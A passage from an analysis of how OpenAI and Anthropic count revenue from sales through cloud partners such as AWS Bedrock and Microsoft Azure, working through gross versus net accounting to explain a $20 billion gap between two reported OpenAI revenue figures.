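OpenAI's revenue briefly seemed to be stronger evidence. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 29 September that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion and its revenue from businesses had more than doubled since the start of July. That timing was consistent with a surge of new customers from AWS.

Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put the figure at $50 billion. OpenAI had produced the earlier, higher figure for investors who wanted to compare the company with Anthropic, which counts sales through partners differently.

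Suppose the insurer spends $100 on a model through a cloud provider, which keeps $16. If the developer counts the sale in full, it records $100 of revenue and $16 of expenses. If it counts the sale net, it records $84 of revenue. The developer keeps $84 either way, but its reported revenue is 19 percent higher under the first method.

Accountants choose between the methods by determining whether a company is the principal in the sale or an agent. That depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). Anthropic regards itself as the principal. OpenAI has a reasonable case for counting its Bedrock sales net, because AWS runs the model, bills the customer and provides first-line support.

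The $16 in the example is close to what Anthropic pays. Reuters calculated that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar Anthropic earned through them in 2025, or $351 million. Anthropic gets 48 percent of its revenue through clouds, so subtracting their share would lower its total by about 8 percent. That is consistent with the estimate of 6 to 10 percent that a person familiar with its finances gave Axios.

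A fee of that size cannot explain OpenAI's $20 billion gap. If partners kept 16 percent and OpenAI recorded the rest, customers would have to spend $125 billion a year through partners, far more than the $70 billion total. OpenAI must therefore be leaving out most or all of what customers pay through at least some partners.

The reports differ on how much partner revenue OpenAI's figure leaves out. Mills wrote that OpenAI records only its share of certain partner sales. Reuters' *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* states that OpenAI does not include revenue from sales through partners such as AWS and Google Cloud. OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter was $6.7 billion, or about $27 billion a year, so even the lower September figure of nearly $50 billion represents very fast growth. None of that growth came from sales on Bedrock if Reuters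 is right, but some did if OpenAI records its share of those sales. Neither report gives an amount.

The $70 billion figure was meant to count partner sales in full, so it should include Bedrock's sales. But it also includes sales through other partners, above all Microsoft. Since April, Microsoft has paid OpenAI no share of what it earns from reselling OpenAI's products on Azure. OpenAI therefore has no share of those sales to record, and their full value would appear in the $20 billion gap. The reports do not split the $20 billion by partner, but most of it is probably Azure's, because by September Azure had been selling OpenAI's models for more than three years, while Bedrock had been selling the frontier models to all its customers for only four months.
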